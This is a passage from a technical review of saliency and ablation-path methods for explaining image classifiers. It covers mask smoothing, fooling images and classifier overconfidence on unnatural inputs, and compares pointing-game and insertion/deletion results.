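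A narrow blur may also leave the object recognisable at the end of the path. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie note in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2025) that networks trained on randomly blurred or recoloured images may be at least as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original. The network may then keep predicting the class all along an ablation path to such a baseline. Choi and colleagues also use corrupted ImageNet photographs to show that Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline works poorly when the photograph is itself blurred. A wider blur makes these problems less likely but takes the altered images further from ordinary photographs.

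Choi and colleagues propose finding a separate baseline for each network and photograph. They first change the network's weights by one gradient step that increases its error on the photograph, so that it partly "unlearns" the image. Then they search, in ten steps, for a small change to the photograph that makes the original network's class probabilities match those of the altered network. They use the changed photograph as the baseline. The total change has a fixed Euclidean length of 0.25.

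They tested this baseline with Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet networks. A network's confidence should rise steadily from the baseline to the photograph. The rank correlation between confidence and position along the path was 0.89 to 0.99 with this baseline, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The area under the insertion curve was 0.56 to 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

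The steady rise is not very impressive, because the path is very short and its direction comes from a search for lower network confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each by about 0.0006, or a sixth of one grey level on the usual scale of 256. Choi and colleagues report that their baseline can erase or cover the features the network uses, but a person would still see the object after a change this small.

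This makes the baseline a doubtful endpoint for an ablation path, although they did not test that use. Every image along the path would look like the original, so the mask would show which parts of a faint pattern change the classifier's confidence, rather than which parts of the object the classifier can do without.

### One importance map for the whole path

Two later papers optimise nearly the same scores as Sagemüller and Verdier, though neither cites them. *Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2024) searches for a single map with one number per pixel and derives all the masks from it. It smooths the map, sharpens its transitions, subtracts a threshold and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Here a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel. With a threshold of 1, pixels with map values of 2, 0 and −1 get mask values of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Lowering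 the threshold to −0.5 raises these to 0.92, 0.62 and 0.38. Twenty decreasing thresholds give twenty masks, each revealing more of the image than the last.

This construction keeps the masks monotone and between 0 and 1 without any repairs. A numerical solver finds the thresholds that space the masks evenly by area, which replaces the speed reset. But a pixel with a higher map value is more visible in every mask. On an ablation path, the order of two pixels can change, with one more heavily masked at t = 0.3 and the other at t = 0.7.

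Singh and Namboodiri also measure area differently, by adding up the squares of the mask values. A mask of 0.5 everywhere therefore counts as a quarter of the image instead of half. They use the mask value to set how strongly to blur each pixel, instead of blending the photograph with one baseline. Intermediate images therefore look out of focus in places, rather than showing a faint sharp picture over a blurred one.

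Their score is the class logit, summed over the masks. In their main tests they combine it with the logit for the complementary masks, much as the contrastive score does with probabilities. A logit has no upper limit, so the search can keep raising the score after the probability is close to 1. They plotted the logit for one photograph as it was revealed, and during the search, intermediate images came to score higher than the complete photograph. They attribute this to the small masks already revealing everything relevant, so that larger ones can only add irrelevant regions that lower the score.

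They compared the method with the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient), Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's late features. They tested two networks, ResNet8 and VGG16, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), all at 32 by 32 pixels. Their method had the largest difference between the insertion and deletion areas in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.615, followed by Guided Backpropagation at 0.469. For ResNet8 on MNIST, Guided Backpropagation scored higher, 0.476 to 0.463.

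The test filled removed pixels with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings, so the method's lead doesn't depend on using the same blur in the search and the test. However, none of the four competing methods searches for a mask, so the scores don't show that a sequence of masks is better than a single well-chosen one. Singh and Namboodiri compare their method with mask optimisers only visually, on a few ImageNet photographs.

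### A network that predicts the order

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes Ra-NEM, a method that trains a second network, a decoder, to turn the classifier's internal features into a heatmap. The classifier stays fixed, and no new search is needed for each photograph.

During training, the program picks k at random, keeps the decoder's k highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the decoder to raise the probability of the original class. Since every k is equally likely, the average probability over many draws estimates the area under the insertion curve, which is the retaining score of the heatmap's path.

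Selecting the top k pixels is an all-or-nothing operation, so its gradient is useless. Møller and colleagues add random noise to the ranking, so pixels near the cut-off swap places between draws. They then compute the gradient as if the cut-off were a smooth sigmoid, but the classifier still receives masks containing only zeros and ones. Unlike the other two methods, this method doesn't smooth its masks.

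They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised these curves directly, but the two earlier methods came very close. Their treatment of deletion is also less general than it appears. Their formula for deletion removes the least important pixels first, so with the same filling its area is always 1 minus the insertion area. In the usual test, which removes the most important pixels first, the two areas can vary separately. The training objective rewards only keeping the class and does not measure whether removing the top-ranked pixels loses it.

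Møller and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of a single ranking. It can contain the best set of pixels of every size only if each best set includes all the smaller ones. Suppose a dog's head is the best single region to keep, but the body and tail together are the best pair. A ranking that starts with the head can't have the best pair as its first two regions. Ablation paths have the same limitation because they are monotone too.

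Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, using the insertion area with a blurred baseline minus the deletion area with a black one:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier decoder method) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

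Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16. It led RISE on ResNet50 and Integrated Gradients on ViT, but Møller and colleagues call the differences on those two classifiers highly significant except in these two comparisons. Five repeat trainings for ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all above RISE but below the 0.607 in the main results.

Another test measured how much of the image had to be blacked out, starting with the most important parts, before the classifier's prediction changed. For ResNet50, this was 16.8 per cent with Ra-NEM, 24.2 per cent with RISE and 31.3 per cent with Integrated Gradients. This result is more informative than the insertion area because the decoder was not trained to make the class disappear.

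The scores depend heavily on the filling that replaces the missing pixels. For ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when both curves used black and 0.261 when both used blur. Part of the drop may occur because the blur is mild, averaging over only 11 by 11 pixels. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods is still stable. Ra-NEM does stay first, but RISE scores higher than Integrated Gradients with each of the three fillings used alone and lower (0.253 against 0.332) in the main test, which combines blur and black.

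They also randomised the classifier's weights and found almost no correlation between the old and new heatmaps (0.051 on average). This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the decoder does more than outline the object. The decoder works from the classifier's features, so scrambling those features would change its output even if it had only learned to outline objects.

### What each search costs

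| | Sagemüller and Verdier | Singh and Namboodiri | Møller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search adjusts | about 20 separate masks | one importance map | the weights of a decoder |
| Masked images before first use | none | none | about 600,000 |
| Masked images per new photograph | about 1,000 | 8,000 (small images), 16,000 (ImageNet) | none |

The figures for Singh and Namboodiri are based on 20 masks and 200 rounds for the small images, doubled to include the complementary masks, and on 800 rounds for ImageNet, without complementary masks. Ra-NEM trains on each of 10,000 photographs ten times, using six values of k each time. This takes as many masked images as 600 ablation-path searches, so training a decoder makes little sense for explaining a few photographs. Training took 700 to 980 seconds on one consumer graphics card, depending on the classifier. Each heatmap then took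 about 0.004 seconds, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

Ra-NEM is fast, but it never checks the heatmap against the classifier's response to the particular photograph. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason for its weaker results, since the decoder sometimes highlights the wrong area and nothing corrects it. A possible remedy, which they did not test, is to start a short path search from the predicted order instead of the straight path.

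## Why classifiers respond unpredictably to altered images

All of these searches depend on the classifier's output for altered photographs. These images can lack fine detail or contain half-blended pixels, sharp mask edges, or irregular patterns found by a gradient search.

### How images on a path become unnatural

Every image on the straight path, except the two ends, consists entirely of partly blended pixels, so a search that starts on this path starts with blended images. Sagemüller and Verdier push the mask values towards 0 or 1 to avoid these blends, but their results show little benefit. When they tested the contrastive score on 100 images, the pointing-game score was higher without this sharpening, at 80.5 against 76.4 per cent on the VOC dataset and 46.2 against 40.6 per cent on COCO. Sharpening did slightly better on the harder VOC images. The pointing game checks only the location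 of one pixel, so the blends may still disturb the classifier in ways that it does not detect.

Replacing pixels avoids the blends but creates edges that were not in the photograph. If a path replaces single pixels in random order, about half of all neighbouring pairs at t = 0.5 consist of one original and one replaced pixel, so the image is full of specks. A path that removes connected areas creates fewer edges, but the network may respond to a long, crisp edge as it does to the outline of an object, and the shape of the mask can carry information about the class. Sagemüller and Verdier smooth their masks to avoid such edges, but they do not report how the classifier responds to edges alone.

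With a blurred baseline, fine detail fades along the path, and the last images have almost none. How early it disappears depends on how the mask acts. If the mask blends the image with the baseline, a mask value of 0.1 leaves at least 90 per cent of the contrast of every detail. If the mask instead sets the strength of a blur at each pixel, as in Singh and Namboodiri's method, even a slight blur nearly removes the finest detail. A Gaussian blur with a width of 2 pixels leaves less than 1 per cent of the contrast of stripes with a period of 4 pixels.

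Sagemüller and Verdier also tried variable blur but preferred blending. For boundary-straddling pairs, the pointing-game score on COCO was 39.5 per cent with variable blur and 48.3 per cent with blending, although variable blur scored slightly higher on VOC (75.2 against 72.2 per cent). As a possible reason, they suggest that the classifier probably behaves quite differently once the highest frequencies are missing.

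Adversarial masks can appear at any point on the path, because the search follows the gradient at every point. They change or preserve the predicted class through small, irregular alterations, and an unusually high score can be a sign of them. When Sagemüller and Verdier smoothed the masks with only a small filter, many boundary-straddling pairs had unusually high scores. This group disappeared once the filter size reached 5 pixels, and accuracy in the pointing game rose. They conclude that the high-scoring pairs were adversarial.

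They did not test the four problems separately. An image halfway along a path may have all of them at once, so a strange output doesn't show which one caused it.

### Probabilities that must add up to 1

Training does not specify what a classifier should output for unnatural images, but the softmax still gives the known classes probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. With 1,000 classes, a logit of 20 for "bee" and 10 for every other class gives "bee" a probability of 96 per cent. Logits of −5 for "bee" and −15 for the rest give the same result. An image that produces the second set of logits might contain hardly anything that the network associates with bees, as long as it contains even less that the network associates with other classes.

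Kazanskii and Kasianov write in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) that modern vision systems remain highly sensitive to inputs that depart from their training data. But classifiers do not always assign a high probability to an unfamiliar image. In a CIFAR-10 experiment described in *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), with trucks as the unfamiliar class, the classifier was rarely overconfident in a wrong class.

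Those trucks were ordinary photographs, but artificial images can produce a more lopsided response. In *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), a network assigned every image of pure random noise to three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while it spread photographs of unfamiliar objects more evenly. That network had seen noise images in training, so one trained without them may behave differently. A consistent bias of this kind, such as the missingness bias in the brain scans with black patches, is worse for an attribution than random errors because it does not average out over many masks.

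A developer could also deliberately build a classifier that detects artificial inputs and responds to them differently. Sagemüller and Verdier believe this could mislead any attribution method that uses only the classifier's outputs.

### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to create images for each of a network's classes, hoping for recognisable pictures. Their program made random changes to an image and kept the result if the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image. In one version, it changed pixels individually, which produced static. In the other, it changed a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

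Within 50 rounds, LeNet, a network for handwritten digits, classified unrecognisable images as each of the digits with a probability of 99.99 per cent. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median probability over the 1,000 classes was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent. With the regular patterns, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds. Following the gradient, as a path search does, produced mostly unrecognisable images that were classified with a probability of 99.99 per cent.

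Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because a classifier only has to learn to separate the classes. Its boundaries therefore divide up the whole space of images, and the region for a class can be far larger than the part its training photographs occupy. An image deep inside the region may then get a very high probability for that class without resembling any of those photographs.

The images did bear some relation to their assigned classes. The one for "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Removing some of the repeated elements from a pattern often slightly lowered the probability of the assigned class. Many of the images also fooled other networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top class for 64 per cent of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about 20 per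 cent. So the images relied on both features that several networks had learned and quirks of a single network.

Retraining the ImageNet classifier with the images in an extra "fooling" class cut its median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. For the digit classifier, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks inevitably produces high-confidence predictions far from the data. A ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers are piecewise affine, meaning that they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs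 plus a constant.

The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. Since there are finitely many regions, all convex, αx eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. Suppose two classes have logits of 0.3α and 0.2α + 1 in this last region. They tie at α = 10. The first class has a probability of 99.3 per cent at α = 60 and 99.995 per cent at α = 110.

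The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. The theorem also requires α to grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so they acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to images.

They tested how much of the effect remains when pixel values stay within the permitted range. For their CIFAR-10 network, they had to multiply random noise by a median factor of 8.1 before the network gave one class a probability of 99.9 per cent. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, which at that factor sets about 88 per cent of them to the maximum. For 99.9 per cent of the clipped images, the network still gave one class a probability above 95 per cent.

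The theorem shows that nothing in a ReLU network makes its confidence decline with distance from the training data. It doesn't predict high confidence anywhere on an ablation path, because the images there are mixtures of two valid images and so stay within the permitted range of pixel values.

In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of contributions from the training examples, and each contribution fades as the input gets farther from its example. When an input is far from all the examples, the logits are nearly equal, and so are the class probabilities.

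Hein and colleagues also tried to lower the confidence of ReLU networks by adding noise images to the training set and rewarding the networks for giving every class equal probability on them. On new noise, the average top probability of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 82.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. A gradient search near the noise images still raised the average to 98.5 per cent. When training included a similar search, the average after the gradient search was only 11.2 per cent. But neither kind of training had much effect on photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with other classes, and the average there stayed at about 76 per cent. A half-erased photograph looks more like another photograph than like noise, so training on noise may do little to lower confidence on the images along an ablation path.

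*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) makes the broader objection that developers usually choose the extra images for such training by rules of thumb, such as adding noise, corrupting photographs or mixing classes. These rules don't target the regions where overconfidence is most likely.

### Tests on later networks

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeats the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also introduces a simpler attack, also called SPOOF. The attack starts from a black image and tries 50,000 changes, each to one colour value of one random pixel, keeping each change that raises the probability of the target class. The table shows the median probability of the target class over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

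| Network | Static, 2014 settings | Patterns, 2014 settings | SPOOF | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 51.6% | 98.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 79.5% | 99.6% | 3.62% |

The 2014 settings allow only 8,000 attempts per class for static and 2,000 for patterns. With 50,000 attempts, static reached 99.9 per cent on AlexNet, 79.5 per cent on ResNet-50 and 99.5 per cent on ViT-B/16.

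The transformer was the easiest to fool with static. It isn't piecewise affine, because it has attention layers and smooth activation functions, so the theorem on ReLU networks cannot explain its confidence. Retraining with fooling images as an extra class protected ResNet-50 against static, reducing its median confidence to 2.6 per cent. SPOOF still achieved median confidence above 97 per cent on all three retrained networks, though with up to 150,000 attempts.

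Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the state of the art, but its design dates from 2020, and ResNet-50's from 2015. Their results show that the problem persists in models newer than AlexNet, but not how the newest vision models would perform.

An almost black image with a few coloured pixels resembles the last images on an ablation path to a black baseline. SPOOF can give those pixels any colour, but a mask can only mix the photograph's colours with the baseline's. A path search therefore has much less freedom to make the classifier see a class that isn't in the photograph. However, a sparse subset of the photograph's own pixels can sometimes be enough for a confident classification.

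### Folds in the decision boundary

A classifier's confident responses to images unlike any photograph matter only if ablation paths reach those images. Sagemüller and Verdier attribute paths running into adversarial images to the shape of the decision boundary. They suggest that the boundary is heavily crinkled, with thin folds of a class region reaching much closer to the original image than most of the region does, while remaining connected to it. This is their interpretation of how optimised paths behave. They illustrate it with a two-dimensional sketch, which they call very crude, and did not map the boundary of a real network.

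The difference between folds and islands affects the score. The quirky four-region classifier has a fold. Images trigger its quirk when D is mostly faded and C is mostly intact, and some of these images also keep at least half of A. Removing the regions in the order D, B, A, C therefore passes from the images that keep A to those that trigger the quirk without losing the class, so this order ties for the best retaining score of 0.875. The path is monotone because following the fold only requires removing more of the image.

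If the quirk also requires at least three quarters of A to be gone, the images that trigger it form an island. The same path then loses the class at t = 0.625, when A is half gone, and regains it at t = 0.6875. Its score drops to 0.8125, and the orders that remove A last now score highest. The retaining score therefore drops when a path jumps to an island, but not when it follows a fold.

A fold of another class can mislead the dissipating score in the same way if it lies close to the original photograph. A path can then reach the fold through a small irregular change, and the classifier stops predicting the original class almost immediately, while the object is still fully visible. Sagemüller and Verdier found boundary-straddling pairs of paths more reliable than single paths. They suggest that two similar paths are less likely to follow adversarial masks for both classes at the same time,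 although they don't rule it out.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe class regions that extend much further than thin folds. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability of a chosen class exceeded 90 per cent. After collecting many such images, they measured in how many directions the images varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

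(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance in one of a set of independent directions. With two equal variances the ratio is 2, and with variances of 9 and 1 it is only 1.22, because one direction dominates.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with roughly 20. Salvatore and colleagues infer that each class region fills so much of the space that every image lies close to every class. They also report that, across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions better resisted adversarial changes.

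However, the ratio partly reflects the starting points. Random noise varies in every direction, so images that differ only slightly from it do too. The measurement shows that the class regions come close to random noise almost everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about the images near a photograph.

Masks can also change an image in far fewer directions than unrestricted edits can. A mask has one value per pixel, while a colour image has three, and smoothing correlates neighbouring values. For random masks, a 7-pixel-wide Gaussian blur reduces the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, from about 50,000 to about 160. This may be why the suspiciously high scores disappeared with larger filters, although a low-dimensional set of masks can still contain adversarial ones.

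### Robustness off the manifold and readable gradients

A network's response to unnatural changes also affects how its gradients look. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared attributions with the tangent space of the data manifold, the directions in which an image can change slightly and still look natural. They estimated this space with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and split each attribution into a part within the space and a part at right angles to it.

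For handwritten digits, the part within the tangent space had visible structure, while the rest looked like scattered spots. Participants in a user study, who did not know the hypothesis, also judged the tangent parts to be more structured. High test accuracy alone did not bring the gradients into the tangent space. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, improved the alignment on all the datasets.

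Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that, for very small changes, a network's gradient lies along the manifold exactly to the extent that the network is robust to changes off it. Adding a little noise u to an image changes the output by about the gradient times u. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is restricted to off-manifold directions, it is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. For a gradient whose off-manifold part has length 4 and whose part along the manifold has length 3, off-manifold noise accounts for 16/25, or 64 per cent, of the average squared change.

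They also point out that even an ideal classifier has no defined output off the manifold. It would compute the probability of "bee" by comparing how likely each class is to produce the image, but if no class ever produces a half-faded bee, the calculation divides zero by zero. So there is no correct probability to check a real classifier's output against for such an image.

In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found that ordinary networks responded more strongly to random changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Robust training at first reduced the off-manifold response and left the on-manifold response roughly constant. When they increased it further, both responses fell and accuracy dropped steeply. They argue that a classifier needs to respond to differences between natural images, so weakening that response reduces accuracy, while weakening the off-manifold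 response does not. They measured how readable the gradients were by comparing them with those of an image-generating model. The similarity was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness, where the networks were still accurate.

A path search on an ordinary network follows a gradient with a large off-manifold part, which helps explain why it finds adversarial masks so easily. A robust network should have fewer such directions for the search to follow, but the theorem covers only very small changes, and an ablation path ends by replacing the whole image. A more readable gradient is also not necessarily more faithful. If an ordinary network responds strongly to unnatural changes, its noisy gradient describes that response correctly.

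## The case for smooth masks and step-by-step inspection

An ordinary network has many directions that can mislead a path search, and the search can follow them because it adjusts each mask pixel separately. Fong and Vedaldi, like Sagemüller and Verdier, therefore restrict the masks and leave the classifier unchanged. Their masks vary gradually across the image, so they can remove a dog's head but not scattered specks.

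Proponents of ablation paths argue that smooth masks avoid most adversarial effects. They also argue that people can inspect the result, because each step is an actual image that anyone can run through the classifier. Suppose a path has removed the background of a bee photograph by t = 0.6, and the classifier still gives "bee" a probability of 0.95. A sceptic can look at that image and repeat the measurement, which isn't possible for the brightness of a pixel in a gradient heatmap.

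Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to certain inputs. For a photograph of a robin, the rule might be that the answer stays "robin" unless the bird disappears. The rule's faithfulness can be measured as the share of altered images for which it predicts the classifier's response correctly. They accept that a network's odd responses to artificial patterns are part of its behaviour, but they want to describe how it works under normal conditions, where such patterns hardly ever occur.

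### Ways to keep a mask smooth

Fong and Vedaldi wanted to avoid masks that stop the network from recognising an object while leaving it plainly visible, and they give two examples. One mask formed intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. The other left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky.

One remedy is a total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi cube each difference before adding them up, which favours soft edges. A jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in ten steps of 0.1 adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Without cubing, both would add 1. The penalty isn't enough by itself, though. Judging by the listed settings, the search that distorted the sky already used it at the strength Fong and Vedaldi later adopted as standard.

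The search therefore also uses a low-resolution mask. It adjusts a 28 by 28 grid of values, which the program enlarges eightfold and blurs, so it controls 784 numbers instead of 50,176. The program also randomly shifts the mask relative to the image by up to three pixels during the search. A pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels fails under most of these shifts, but a mask that covers the whole cup is hardly affected.

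Sagemüller and Verdier rely on a Gaussian filter to smooth each mask after every round. This avoids having to balance a penalty against the score, but it requires choosing the filter's width.

### Fixing the area instead of penalising it

Fong and Vedaldi's search combines the class score, the mask's area and its roughness in a weighted sum. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that these quantities have no common unit. Changing the weights gives different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

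They instead look for the smooth mask that keeps the class score highest at each of six fixed areas, from 5 to 80 per cent of the image. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that scores at least as high as the whole photograph.

The program enforces the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with an ideal list of zeros and ones, where 1 means that a pixel stays. If 30 per cent of a ten-pixel image should stay, the ideal list has seven zeros and three ones. A mask of 0.3 everywhere has the right average, but it differs from the ideal list by 0.3 at seven positions and by 0.7 at three, so the squared errors add up to 2.1. The comparison therefore discourages partly blended pixels as well as wrong areas.

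Ordinary smoothing averages neighboring mask values, which pulls them away from 0 and 1. Averaging the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, so no pixel is fully kept. Fong and colleagues take the largest weighted value instead of the sum. With weights of ½, 1 and ½, the row becomes 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, which still changes gradually but reaches 1.

They point out that an extremal mask describes a whole family of alterations, since no smaller smooth mask preserves the score as well. This is true only if the search found the best mask for every smaller area, which a gradient search can't guarantee. They also present the method as freer of adjustable settings than it is, according to Sagemüller and Verdier, who count at least five fixed constants in its examples.

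Fong and colleagues also found that, for 98.45 per cent of the ImageNet validation photographs, the class score rose steadily as the masks revealed more of the image. This gives only limited support to heatmaps taken from the class transition, which need the predicted class to change only once along the path, because the test covers only areas smaller than the extremal one. If they used their standard six areas, a photograph whose extremal mask covers 5 or 10 per cent of the image passed automatically, because there was at most one smaller area to check. They also optimised the mask for each area separately, so a pixel visible at 5 per cent may be hidden at 10, which an ablation path doesn't allow.

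### Averaging, pairing and repeating the search

A mask that exploits an oddity of the network may not recur in another search, whereas masks that preserve the object tend to agree. RISE uses this by averaging over many random masks, and Fong and colleagues add up their masks for four different areas when they need a heatmap. Sagemüller and Verdier think combining masks dilutes adversarial ones more than it prevents them. The individual masks still have to be fairly smooth, or the adversarial contributions dominate and the average looks like noise.

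Averaging also reduces only the errors that vary from mask to mask. Averaging over nine masks shrinks independent errors to about a third of their size, but it doesn't reduce an error that every mask causes, such as a bias towards one class whenever part of the image is blurred.

A boundary-straddling pair instead relies on comparing its two masks. The step that pulls the masks together shrinks a difference of δ at a pixel to (1 − ζ)δ + ζδ², where ζ sets the strength of the pull. With ζ = 0.5, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.055, but a difference of 0.9 shrinks only to 0.855. Faint differences across the image therefore fade quickly, while strong ones in a few places remain. An adversarial pattern can still persist if the gradient restores it in every round.

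SEAMS, the soft-mask method of Trędowicz and colleagues, has no smoothness penalty and relies on random variation. At each step it fills the removed parts with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph. It then randomly crops, rotates, blurs or recolours the result before passing it to the network. To compare SEAMS with other methods, Trędowicz and colleagues ran three searches per photograph and took the median mask value at each pixel. If the three masks have values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at some pixel, the median is 0.1, so taking the median removes a region that only one search highlighted.

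Searches from five random starting points on the same network produced similar masks, with an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 between masks from two different networks. Random variation in the search therefore explains little of the difference between networks. But this stability doesn't show that the network used the pixels selected by the mask in the original photograph, because a search can find the same artefact every time.

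In a test that removes the least important pixels first and fills them with a uniform colour, SEAMS scored 68.1 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 59.3 for the mask-optimising method iGOS++ and 55.7 for extremal perturbations. SEAMS did worse than iGOS++ when the test removed the most important pixels first and filled the gaps from their surroundings, scoring 39.7 against 27.4, where lower is better. These results fit its objective, which rewards pixels that are sufficient for the answer rather than necessary. The tests compare complete methods, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from repeating the search.

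The class probability depends heavily on what fills the removed pixels. Across ten photographs, the pixels that SEAMS kept gave the class an average probability of 0.934 with a blurred background and 0.682 with a grey one. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of cuckoo, the probability fell from 1.00 to 0.26. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the kept pixels as sufficient only together with the filling.

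They also checked whether SEAMS scores well merely because the same network is used to produce and score the mask. They kept the top 10 per cent of pixels from a search on ViT-S/16 and filled in the rest from their surroundings. ViT-S/16 then gave the class a probability of 58.8 per cent, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which wasn't used in the search, gave it 53.6 per cent. But keeping a random 10 per cent of the pixels gave 51.6 and 43.9 per cent. Randomly kept pixels are spread evenly enough for the filling to reconstruct much of the photograph, so most of the score on this test doesn't depend on choosing the right pixels. With 20 per cent of the pixels, SEAMS beat random selection more clearly on ViT-S/16, by 81.3 to 66.1 per cent.

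### How much smoothing is enough

Sagemüller and Verdier know of no way to tell in advance how wide the filter has to be. They suggest using the path scores as a guide, and boundary-straddling pairs show why this could work. If two nearly identical paths cross the decision boundary at about the same t, the retaining score of one is about t and the dissipating score of the other is about 1 − t, so they add up to roughly 1. A total near 2 means that the classifier keeps the class almost to the end of one path but loses it almost at once on the other. Since both paths hide nearly the same parts of the object, the small difference between them must be determining the classification.

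The high-scoring group of paths disappeared at a filter size of 5 pixels, and pointing-game accuracy, measured on 100 COCO images, rose to a peak at 7. The histogram of scores needs no annotations, so it can serve as a warning sign when nobody has marked the objects. This warning sign is incomplete because a wider filter restricts the search and so tends to lower scores anyway. The rise in accuracy is the independent evidence that the vanished paths were bad explanations, but it comes from that one small sample. An adversarial mask with an ordinary score also would not stand out in the histogram.

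Too much smoothing causes a different error. In one of Sagemüller and Verdier's examples, a heavily smoothed heatmap for a dog shrank to a single spot in a corner of the image. The mask still covered enough of the head to keep the class, but its maximum lay in front of the nose. They believe the mask settles in the corner because most of its edge then falls outside the image, where smoothing can't act on it. The geometry supports this explanation. A disc of radius r has an edge of length 2πr, while a quarter-disc of the same area fitted into a corner has a radius of 2r and a curved edge of length πr.

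For paths optimised for the contrastive score, this effect completely hid the benefit of smoothing, and accuracy fell steadily as the filter grew. Multiplying the heatmap by a window that suppresses values near the border corrected the effect. This correction assumes that objects are seldom near the border, so it mislocates objects that are there.

### Results on the pointing game

Sagemüller and Verdier ran the pointing game with ResNet-50 on two sets of everyday photographs, VOC07 and COCO. They made a separate heatmap of the classifier's output for each annotated class and counted a hit if the heatmap's highest pixel lay on an object of that class. A trivial baseline always points at the centre of the image. The table shows the percentage of hits on the first 100 images of each dataset.

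| Method | Filter | VOC07 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | – | 71.4 | 26.5 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 90.4 | 48.9 |
| Single retaining path | 8 px | 44.0 | 30.2 |
| Contrastive score | 2 px | 73.8 | 38.8 |
| Contrastive score | 7 px | 52.4 | 32.5 |
| Contrastive score with window | 7 px | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| Boundary-straddling pair | 7 px | 72.2 | 48.3 |

A single retaining path, the simplest version of the method, did far worse on VOC07 than pointing at the centre. The pair of paths came close to Grad-CAM on COCO but barely beat pointing at the centre on VOC07, where many objects are large and central. The window improved the contrastive score on VOC07 by 24 points, but part of that gain must come from pushing the maximum towards the middle, since pointing at the centre already scores 71.4.

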